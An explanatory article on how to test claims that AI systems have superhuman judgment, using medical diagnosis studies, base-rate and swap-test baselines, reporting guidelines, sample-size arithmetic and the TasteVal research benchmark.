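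The model's lead at triage has at least three possible explanations. The model may estimate more accurately than the physicians how common each diagnosis is among patients with a given complaint, it may infer more from the few clues in the file, or it may write longer or broader lists. Suppose the three most common causes of some complaint account for 50% of patients and the five most common for 65%. A physician who always lists those three scores 50%, and a model that always lists all five scores 65%. This gap could arise even if both relied on the same base rates and neither read the notes.

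| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Better priors | Give everyone only the patient's age, sex and main complaint | The model's lead stays about the same |
| Better use of sparse clues | Swap in the vital signs and nurse's note of another patient of the same age and sex with the same complaint | The model's score drops further than the physicians' scores |
| Longer or broader lists | Require exactly five specific diagnoses from everyone, and also score the first one alone | The model's lead shrinks |

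With the full triage file, o1 led the physicians' average by 14.5 percentage points. If it still led by 13 points when both o1 and the physicians had only age, sex and complaint, almost none of its lead would come from the rest of the file. If the lead disappeared, the rest of the file would account for all of it. The evaluator should fix the length of the diagnosis lists in both conditions, because otherwise any remaining lead could come from either knowledge of base rates or longer lists.

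Brodeur and colleagues ran none of these controls. Their three stages are a form of evidence intervention, but every stage includes case evidence. They also did not swap files between patients, which Lotfinia and colleagues did with chest X-rays.

An evaluator could still get a hint from the existing data by sorting the 76 patients by how common their final diagnosis is and checking which patients account for o1's lead. A judge who relies on base rates will do best on patients with common diagnoses. Wei Xing, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that the study doesn't analyze where the model fails, including whether it fails more on patients with atypical symptoms.

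Another study tested 21 models, including GPT-5, on 29 standardized cases that unfolded in stages, and found that they did poorly when they had little information. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but was poor at listing possible diagnoses beforehand. The models tended to settle on a single answer too early, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (2026). The two studies used different cases and scoring, so they don't directly contradict each other. But o1's lead at triage may not extend to other models or other ways of grading a list of diagnoses.

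### Credit for long lists

Another online letter to *Science*, allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, criticizes the scoring in detail. It argues that several of the experiments reward listing over reasoning. For example, the instructions did not limit how many diagnoses o1-preview could give for published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On 101 of these cases, its first diagnosis was right 66.3% of the time, but its first ten included the right one 81.2% of the time.

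In the most widely quoted result, o1-preview's median score on five cases about managing patients was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians. One question, about a patient losing weight without trying, was worth 19 points spread over 22 items. Graders did not deduct points for unnecessary tests. In another experiment, graders rated o1-preview's plan "helpful" even though it proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease.

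The criticism is strongest for the management cases. Even there, a language model's tendency to write long answers probably doesn't explain all of o1-preview's 89% score, because GPT-4 scored only 42%. The criticism is weaker for diagnosis. On the 101 published cases, o1-preview also beat physicians when only the first diagnosis counted, and the emergency department experiment limited everyone to five diagnoses. allenlimd mistakenly says that o1 ranked the right diagnosis first for 67.1% of triage patients. That figure counts a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list, so list length could matter more in that experiment than the letter assumes.

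Asking for a probability for each diagnosis would remove the reward for listing many diagnoses. Under the Brier score, someone who gives five diagnoses 20% each does much worse than someone who gives the right one 80%.

### Probabilities before and after a test

One of the six experiments measures the prior and the response to evidence separately. In a 2021 study by Daniel Morgan and colleagues, 553 American practitioners, mostly physicians, read short cases and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel had derived reference ranges from the medical literature. In 2023, Adam Rodman and colleagues published GPT-4's answers to the same questions, asked 100 times each, and Brodeur and colleagues later did the same with o1-preview.

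The table below shows the median estimates from their results for four conditions, before the test and after a positive result, with the implied likelihood ratio in brackets. The reference column uses the midpoint of each range.

| Condition | Reference | Practitioners | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 33.5% → 55.5% (2.5) | 80% → 95% (4.8) | 72% → 95% (7.4) | 70% → 94.9% (8.0) |
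| Breast cancer | 0.25% → 6% (25) | 5% → 50% (19) | 1.4% → 7.8% (6.0) | 0.3% → 2.8% (9.6) |
| Cardiac ischemia | 2.7% → 6.5% (2.5) | 10% → 70% (21) | 2.5% → 68.7% (86) | 5% → 10.9% (2.3) |
| Urinary tract infection | 0.5% → 4.2% (8.6) | 20% → 80% (16) | 25.6% → 90% (26) | 15% → 90% (51) |

After a positive test for breast cancer, the practitioners' median estimate was 50%, when the right answer was about 6%. Their main mistake was their estimate before the test, 5%, which was 20 times too high. Their estimates implied a likelihood ratio of 19 for the test result, fairly close to the correct 25. If they had started at 0.25% and given the result the same weight, they would have ended at 4.5%, within the reference range of 3% to 9%. o1-preview's final estimate of 2.8% was much closer than theirs, although it gave the result less than half the weight it deserved.

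GPT-4 made the opposite mistake with cardiac ischemia (reduced blood flow to the heart). Its initial estimate of 2.5% was excellent, but it raised that estimate to 68.7% after a positive stress test.

On all four conditions, o1-preview's starting estimate was closer to the reference than the practitioners'. Its response to a positive result was closer only for cardiac ischemia. After negative results, o1-preview and the practitioners were each closer on two conditions. The model's advantage on these cases therefore came mainly from better priors. This makes priors a more plausible explanation for o1's lead at triage, though the two tasks are quite different.

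Four short cases cannot settle the question. The likelihood ratios are approximate, because the median change in a group can differ from the change between its medians, and the reference ranges for urinary infection start at zero. The cases were also publicly available, so o1-preview could have seen the reference answers in training. Still, unlike the emergency department comparison, the experiment records what each judge believed before seeing the evidence and gives each judge both a positive and a negative result for the same patient.

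*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) describes a larger test of this kind, SCT-Bench, which has 750 questions about how a new finding should change a diagnosis or treatment. According to the paper, a model with near-perfect scores on tests of medical knowledge may still do badly on these questions.

### Published cases as a population

A study of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors, appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Unlike the 2025 version, the new study includes physicians who could consult textbooks and search the internet. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that these physicians got 36% of the journal cases right, compared with 22% for physicians without references and 83% for MAI-DxO. References therefore reduced the system's lead from 61 percentage points to 47.

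The comparison still included no specialists or hospital teams. In *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, Сизов (2026) adds that much of the system's improvement comes from stronger underlying models and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes these cases because they are difficult and instructive. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asks whether the system is finding rare diseases instead of recognizing common ones. Suppose a patient's symptoms are 10 times as probable under a rare disease as under a common one, but the common disease is 200 times as frequent in an ordinary clinic. The odds are then 20 to 1 in favor of the common disease, a probability of 95%. If the two diseases appear equally often in the journal, the odds there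 are 10 to 1 in favor of the rare one, a probability of 91%. A doctor who applies the clinic's base rate to such cases in the journal will usually be wrong, even if she weighs the symptoms correctly.

Doctors can adjust if they know where the cases come from, but a model may have learned the journal's base rates from reading many of its cases. The CPC-Bench benchmark contains 7,102 of the journal's cases. A model that has learned these base rates can benefit from them even if it has never seen the test cases.

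Checks for memorization address only part of the problem, and the available ones are weak. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview's answers included the right diagnosis for 79.8% of journal cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% of later ones. Judging from the percentages, there were only 34 later cases, so the difference could easily be chance, but the true drop could also be 20 points. On six older, unpublished cases, the model scored about 20 points higher than physicians using ordinary references, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

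A no-evidence baseline for the journal would tell the model where a case was published and give it only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The 2025 study of MAI-DxO came fairly close to this in one setting, where the system had to give a diagnosis after reading only the opening sentences. But those sentences already describe symptoms, and the physicians did not work under the same restriction, so we can't tell how much of the system's lead over them existed at that stage. An evaluator could also swap test results between patients to see whether the system's final diagnosis follows the results or the opening description.

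Microsoft's researchers also tested the system on records from American emergency departments, where it was right 80% of the time and physicians were right 47% of the time, according to 박. The physicians did better there than on the journal cases, and the system did slightly worse. We would expect this if the journal's unusual mix of diseases had lowered the physicians' accuracy, but the emergency cases may also have been easier for them. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess.

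### Eight conditions

A test that covers only a few diseases also creates its own base rates. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, describe MIRA, an AI agent that questions a simulated patient, orders tests, diagnoses and plans treatment within a copy of a hospital's record system. They tested it on 574 real cases, each with one of eight conditions. On 311 of these, MIRA was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a separate group of six, four of them still in training. 赵 (2026), in *《自然》刊登研究*, gives MIRA's accuracy as 87.1%.

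The study doesn't report a baseline without case evidence, but we can calculate a simple one. In the supplement, Kather (2026) lists 148 patients with appendicitis among the 574, so always answering "appendicitis" would be right 26% of the time. On the 311 shared cases, where the conditions were more evenly balanced, no constant answer would be right more than 14.5% of the time. MIRA's accuracy therefore can't come from giving every patient the same diagnosis.

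A better baseline would match each patient's main complaint to one of the eight conditions. Someone who knew the list could guess appendicitis for pain in the lower right abdomen and a urinary infection for burning urination, without ordering any tests. In a real emergency department, dozens of other conditions cause the same complaints. The short list may have helped the physicians more than MIRA. The four board-certified physicians each saw about 78 cases, enough to notice that the same eight diagnoses kept coming up. An AI agent that starts each case afresh can't learn this unless its developers build it in.

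The record system may also have revealed clues. When MIRA or a physician ordered a test that the real patient never had, the system returned "N/A". If a scan for blood clots in the lungs was available, the patient's real doctors had probably suspected a clot. An evaluator could measure how much this helps by showing a model which tests are available but not their results.

Ferber and colleagues checked whether the simulated patient revealed the diagnosis too early and found no instance in 933 conversations. They also tried to bias MIRA in several ways and report that its performance was stable. This stability shows that MIRA usually keeps its diagnosis when it should, but an evaluator would have to change the decisive findings in a case to test whether the diagnosis changes with them.

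Referees raised several of these problems before publication. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one criticized the use of eight single-diagnosis templates, and another noted that the researchers had left out patients with ambiguous diagnoses and that every patient had needed admission. The referees also saw an early measure of whether MIRA and the physicians prescribed the medicines patients already took at home. MIRA scored 94.6% and the physicians 5.1%, largely because the scoring gave no credit for the standard instruction "continue home meds".

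Ferber and colleagues responded partly by adding the board-certified group, which reduced MIRA's lead in diagnosis from 16.7 points to 9.7. A referee had asked for emergency physicians, but *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists the ten physicians' fields as internal medicine, radiology, and blood diseases and cancer. Kather defends removing a very small number of cases whose records lacked core evidence, arguing that neither people nor MIRA could have had a fair chance at them. 赵 reports that the researchers also accept that simulated patients may give more orderly accounts than real ones, with fewer omissions and contradictions.

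## What a report should show before it claims superhuman judgment

The studies of o1, MAI-DxO and MIRA found that AI systems diagnosed more patients correctly than physicians did, but they did not show that the systems interpreted the evidence better. People use "superhuman" for either claim, so a report should specify which one the word refers to. The four levels below distinguish the two. They are this reference's proposal, and no journal or standards body has adopted them.

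| Level | Claim about the model | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More accurate than these people on this test | Both sides answer the same cases with the same information, the researchers have checked for leakage, and the 95% interval for the model's lead is above zero |
| 2 | Also more accurate than the best no-evidence baseline | The researchers name several baselines in advance, and the interval for the lead over the best one is above zero |
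| 3 | Its answers depend on the case evidence | In swap tests, its answers change more often when they should than when they should not |
| 4 | It reads the evidence better than the people do | People take the same swap tests and do worse, and the model has higher resolution within reference classes |

Suppose a model and a group of radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays from one clinic, and 200 of the patients have pneumonia. The radiologists detect 90% of the pneumonia cases and clear 75% of the healthy patients. The model detects 35% and clears 97%. The swap differences below assume that everyone reads the replacement X-rays as accurately as the originals.

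| | Correct | Swap difference | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 80.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Radiologists | 78.0% | 65 | 0.046 |
| Model | 84.6% | 32 | 0.031 |

The model is more accurate than the radiologists and the constant answer, and its answers depend on the X-rays, so it reaches level 3. But the radiologists are much better at separating ill patients from healthy ones. They get fewer cases right because they say "yes" too often for a clinic where 80% of patients are healthy. A report could give accurate numbers for this model and still be wrong to call it superhuman at reading X-rays.

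A model can also pass level 3 without passing level 1, as did the models that used biological evidence but stated poorly calibrated probabilities. A report should therefore give the result for every level it tested, including those above a level the model failed. It should use the word "superhuman" only for a result at level 4, and only if the people in the comparison were strong at the task. Beating three trainees at level 4 would show that the model reads evidence better than they do, which is not enough to call it superhuman.

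### What existing reporting rules cover

AI companies and medical researchers already have rules for reporting tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for reports on whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover human baselines in detail. A company has to report how many people took the test, how they were recruited, what qualifications, time and resources they had, how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. A company with no human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison.

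The standard has no criterion for base rates, calibration or baselines measured without the case evidence. It warns that multiple-choice tests may contain patterns that reveal the answers, but a company only has to state which format it used. It also covers results under altered testing conditions, which could include a test without the evidence. But its examples are changes to safeguards and tools, and a company that ran no such tests can get full credit by explaining why.

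*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items for research on language models in health care. Under one subitem, researchers should specify how they compared the model with other models, people or standards. Those who evaluate a model on patient records must also report how many patients had the outcome and how many did not. From those two numbers, a reader can work out what score a model would get by giving the same answer for every patient. Researchers must explain how they obtained probabilities and chose thresholds, but they do not have to report whether the probabilities matched what happened.

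*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) added or modified 18 items in an older guideline for diagnostic tests. Its checklist is the strongest of the three on base rates. Researchers must report whether the condition is as common in their data as among the intended patients, and must tabulate the test's results against the true diagnoses. Readers can use that table to calculate sensitivity, specificity and the score from always giving the same answer. The checklist has no item on human baselines or calibration. It has an item on how researchers chose their sample size, but that item is blank in one study's completed copy.

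| Rule | Human baseline | Base rates | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Detailed requirements | None | None |
| TRIPOD-LLM | How researchers made the comparison | Number of patients with and without the outcome | How researchers obtained probabilities, but not their accuracy |
| STARD-AI | None | Results by true diagnosis, and whether the condition is as common as in intended use | None |

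None of the three reporting guidelines requires a no-evidence baseline or a swap test, so a study could follow any of them and still leave open whether the model used the evidence. A badly designed study can also comply by describing its design fully. To judge the design itself, reviewers can use QUADAS-C, a 2021 tool for studies that compare diagnostic tests. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains that it covers comparisons of models with clinicians, including whether both read the same cases and whether each was blind to the other's answers. The checklist by Wei and colleagues covers human baselines more thoroughly.

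### A one-page checklist

The list below is also a proposal. It combines the most useful items from the existing rules with the items those rules lack. The last column shows which levels require each item.

| Item | What to report | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model version, task, people, kind of cases, score and level claimed, in one sentence | All |
| Plan | When the researchers fixed the scores, baselines and reference classes, and what result would have refuted the claim | All |
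| People | Number, qualifications, recruitment, pay, time, tools and practice | 1, 4 |
| Cases | Source, number, exclusions, and how common each outcome is in the test and in real use | All |
| Matching conditions | Any difference between the two sides in cases, dates, information or answer format | 1, 4 |
| Leakage | When the model's training data ends, what it could search, and whether its input included a market price or another doctor's diagnosis | All |
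| Baselines | Scores for a constant answer, the base rate of each reference class, a simple formula, and the model without the evidence | 2 |
| Swap tests | How often correct answers changed after each kind of swap, for each type of finding | 3, 4 |
| People on altered cases | The same figures for the human experts | 4 |
| Calibration | Scores before and after recalibrating both sides, and resolution within reference classes | 4 |
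| Uncertainty | Intervals for the differences, the sample-size calculation, and how many models and settings the researchers tried | All |
| Records | Every answer from every judge, or the reason for withholding them | All |

The simple formula in the baselines row isn't a true no-evidence baseline, because it uses a few facts about each case.

### How many cases a comparison needs

When a model and a group of people answer the same cases, only those where exactly one side is right affect the difference between their scores. Suppose this happens in 20% of cases, and the model's true accuracy is 5 percentage points higher. The model alone is then right in 12.5% of cases and the people alone in 7.5%. The number of cases needed is roughly:

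n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 625

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it will detect a real 5-point lead four times out of five. In 625 cases, the model and the people would differ on about 125, with the model right on 78 and the people on 47.

If the two sides answered different cases, with accuracies of 75% and 70%, each would need about 1,250 cases. Fewer are needed when both answer the same cases, because they tend to find the same ones hard and much of the luck in choosing cases cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons generally for this reason, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that also allows for several answers from each model to the same question.

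With 76 cases, the number of patients in the Boston emergency department study, and the same 20% rate of disagreement, a test can reliably detect only a gap of about 14 points. Level 4 needs more cases than level 1 because the model's loss of accuracy and the people's are both uncertain. If withholding some of the evidence changes whether the model is right in 20% of cases, and independently does the same for the people, detecting a 5-point difference between their losses takes about 1,250 cases.

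These calculations account only for chance in the selection of cases. If two physicians read all 625 cases, the result may be precise for those two, but it is weak evidence about others. Researchers who want to generalize to a profession have to test more of its members.

### TasteVal: choosing experiments

*TasteVal*, published by Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn in October 2026, is a useful test of the scheme because its human comparison is better than most. It has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model or human expert decides which experiments to run, and a fixed AI programmer writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Each gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The tasks are new and unpublished, so the models are unlikely to have seen solutions.

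The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert on a task needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.30, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its final solutions beat the best expert's by a smaller margin, averaging 1.14, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.31, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's scores 1.

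This evidence reaches level 1, with "more efficient" in place of "more accurate". Both sides had the same tasks, budgets and programmer, and the model had to beat the best expert on each task. The interval understates the uncertainty in the margin, because Jaffe and Sherburn treated the experts' results as fixed when they calculated it, and other experts might have done better or worse. The 2.30 figure is also partly indirect, because they compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the results into expert units. They are more confident in the trend across models than in any one model's figure.

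Level 2 requires a baseline that never learns from results. In this test, the case evidence is what the experiments show, and the prior is what a researcher already knows about which methods usually work. A high multiplier can come from the prior alone. For example, if a model's first experiment uses a recipe from a published paper and in 4 hours matches the score that the expert reached after 40 hours, the model gets a multiplier of 10 before it has any results to interpret.

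A fixed default order of experiments would be a better baseline here than the weak solution that marks zero on the scale, which is too easy to beat. Before seeing any results, Opus 5.5 would list about 24 experiments, the number it typically proposed in a run. The programmer would run them in that order until the 40 hours were up and submit whichever scored best. If the list alone achieved a multiplier of 2.2, nearly all of the model's lead would come from prior knowledge. If it achieved 0.5, the lead would come from what the model did with the results. The experts could write lists too, which would show whether the model starts with more knowledge than they do.

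Such a list might do well, because an AI reviewer classified 540 of the models' final solutions by originality and found that every one used or adapted published methods. The experts' solutions all did too. But OpenAI's older o1 mostly made small adjustments to its first working solution and scored only 0.22 on the scale, so routine tuning from a mediocre start is not enough.

*Prior or Feedback?* (2026) makes such a comparison on the narrower problem of adapting neural networks that model physical systems. When each method had 20 trials, a language model did better than random search and a standard automatic tuning method. The paper also notes that in other studies, language models' early gains could come from good default settings, and conventional methods sometimes beat the language models.

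A model reaches level 3 only if its choices depend on the results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested this in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* by shuffling the outcomes of earlier experiments before showing them to language models. The models chose later experiments just as well with the shuffled results as with the true ones. Newer models seem to do better. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), which tested models on choosing genes for laboratory experiments, every language model did worse when it could not see which earlier choices had succeeded. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) found that language models optimizing computer code were good at using what they already knew but weak at open-ended search.

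*TasteVal* includes something close to a removal test, in which the scoring method and the scores were hidden on four tasks. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. This is weak evidence for level 3, because neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks, and the models lost the definition of success along with the feedback. This version did not include Opus 5.5 or the experts. A cleaner test would shuffle the reported scores and leave the task description unchanged.

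In another study, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest possible error. Their predictions clearly reflected some knowledge of what makes an experiment work, but the study's design doesn't separate prior knowledge from information in the earlier results.

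The evidence on level 4 is limited and favors the experts. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first repeated an experiment to measure how much its score varied, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments. These experts were therefore better at judging whether a result was meaningful, which is a large part of reading experimental evidence.

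The result also covers only part of what researchers call taste, because everyone in the test received a problem to work on, and choosing a good problem is a separate skill. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests judgment of AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had compared. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time, so the answer key is partly a matter of opinion.

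### When accuracy is all that matters

A hospital may reasonably care only whether a model's diagnoses are correct. Level 1 is then the right standard, provided the test cases resemble the hospital's own patients. If they don't, the hospital needs to know where the accuracy comes from, because a model that relies on one clinic's base rates may fail at another.

Even a hospital with identical patients has reasons to ask about levels 2 and 3. If a model does as well without the scans, the hospital could stop paying for scans that only the model uses. And a model that only repeats the base rate is no use to a doctor who wants a second opinion.

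### When the evidence cannot be separated

Some tasks have no case evidence that an evaluator can remove. When a model predicts how acceptable most people find some behavior, the description of the behavior is the whole question, so replacing it creates a different question. Likewise, when a model has to prove a theorem, the statement of the theorem is all there is to read.

For tasks like these, a report can mark levels 3 and 4 as not applicable and claim only, for example, that the model predicts social norms better than people do. A correct proof needs no swap test, because mathematicians or software can check each step, and nobody can write a long correct proof just by knowing how often theorems are true. Leakage still matters, since the model may have copied the proof.

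Evaluators shouldn't claim this exemption too quickly. Choosing experiments also looks like a single skill, but evaluators can separate the researcher's first ideas from the results that come back. In forecasting, the news can play the same role as those results.

### Crediting a skill and judging a danger

The levels set a standard for crediting a model with superhuman judgment, so doubt counts against that claim. When safety evaluators ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon, doubt instead counts against the conclusion that the model is safe.

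Suppose a test describes laboratory experiments that went wrong and asks for the cause. A model gets 80% right, and a baseline that never sees the descriptions gets 75%. If a company advertised the model's skill at diagnosing failed experiments, only 5 points of that score would be good support for the claim. But if the model succeeds because it knows which mistakes are most common, that knowledge is still part of the danger, because a novice who asks the model for help will usually get the right answer.

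A model could score high by using clues in the answer options, which wouldn't help anyone in a laboratory. In that case the test overstates the danger, but the model may still have the skill to answer without the clues. The evaluator needs a new test that removes them, and a low score on it is reassuring only if the evaluator tried hard to get the model's best performance and the model's safeguards didn't hold it back.

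*STREAM (ChemBio)* fits this purpose better than the four levels do. It requires companies to state which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. One sample text uses an easy test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model score below that is strong evidence against expert-level ability, and a higher score leads to more testing. The standard also treats a model's best score as important because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm, but picking the best of many attempts would be misleading in a claim of skill.

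The same distinction applies to *TasteVal*, because some AI companies' safety policies treat automated AI research as a capability to watch. If Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 came entirely from known recipes, the model would fail level 3, but a laboratory could still use it to get expert-level results on similar tasks in less than half the computing time. Its advantage might shrink on problems without a published recipe. Until someone tests that, a safety evaluator should count the full 2.3.
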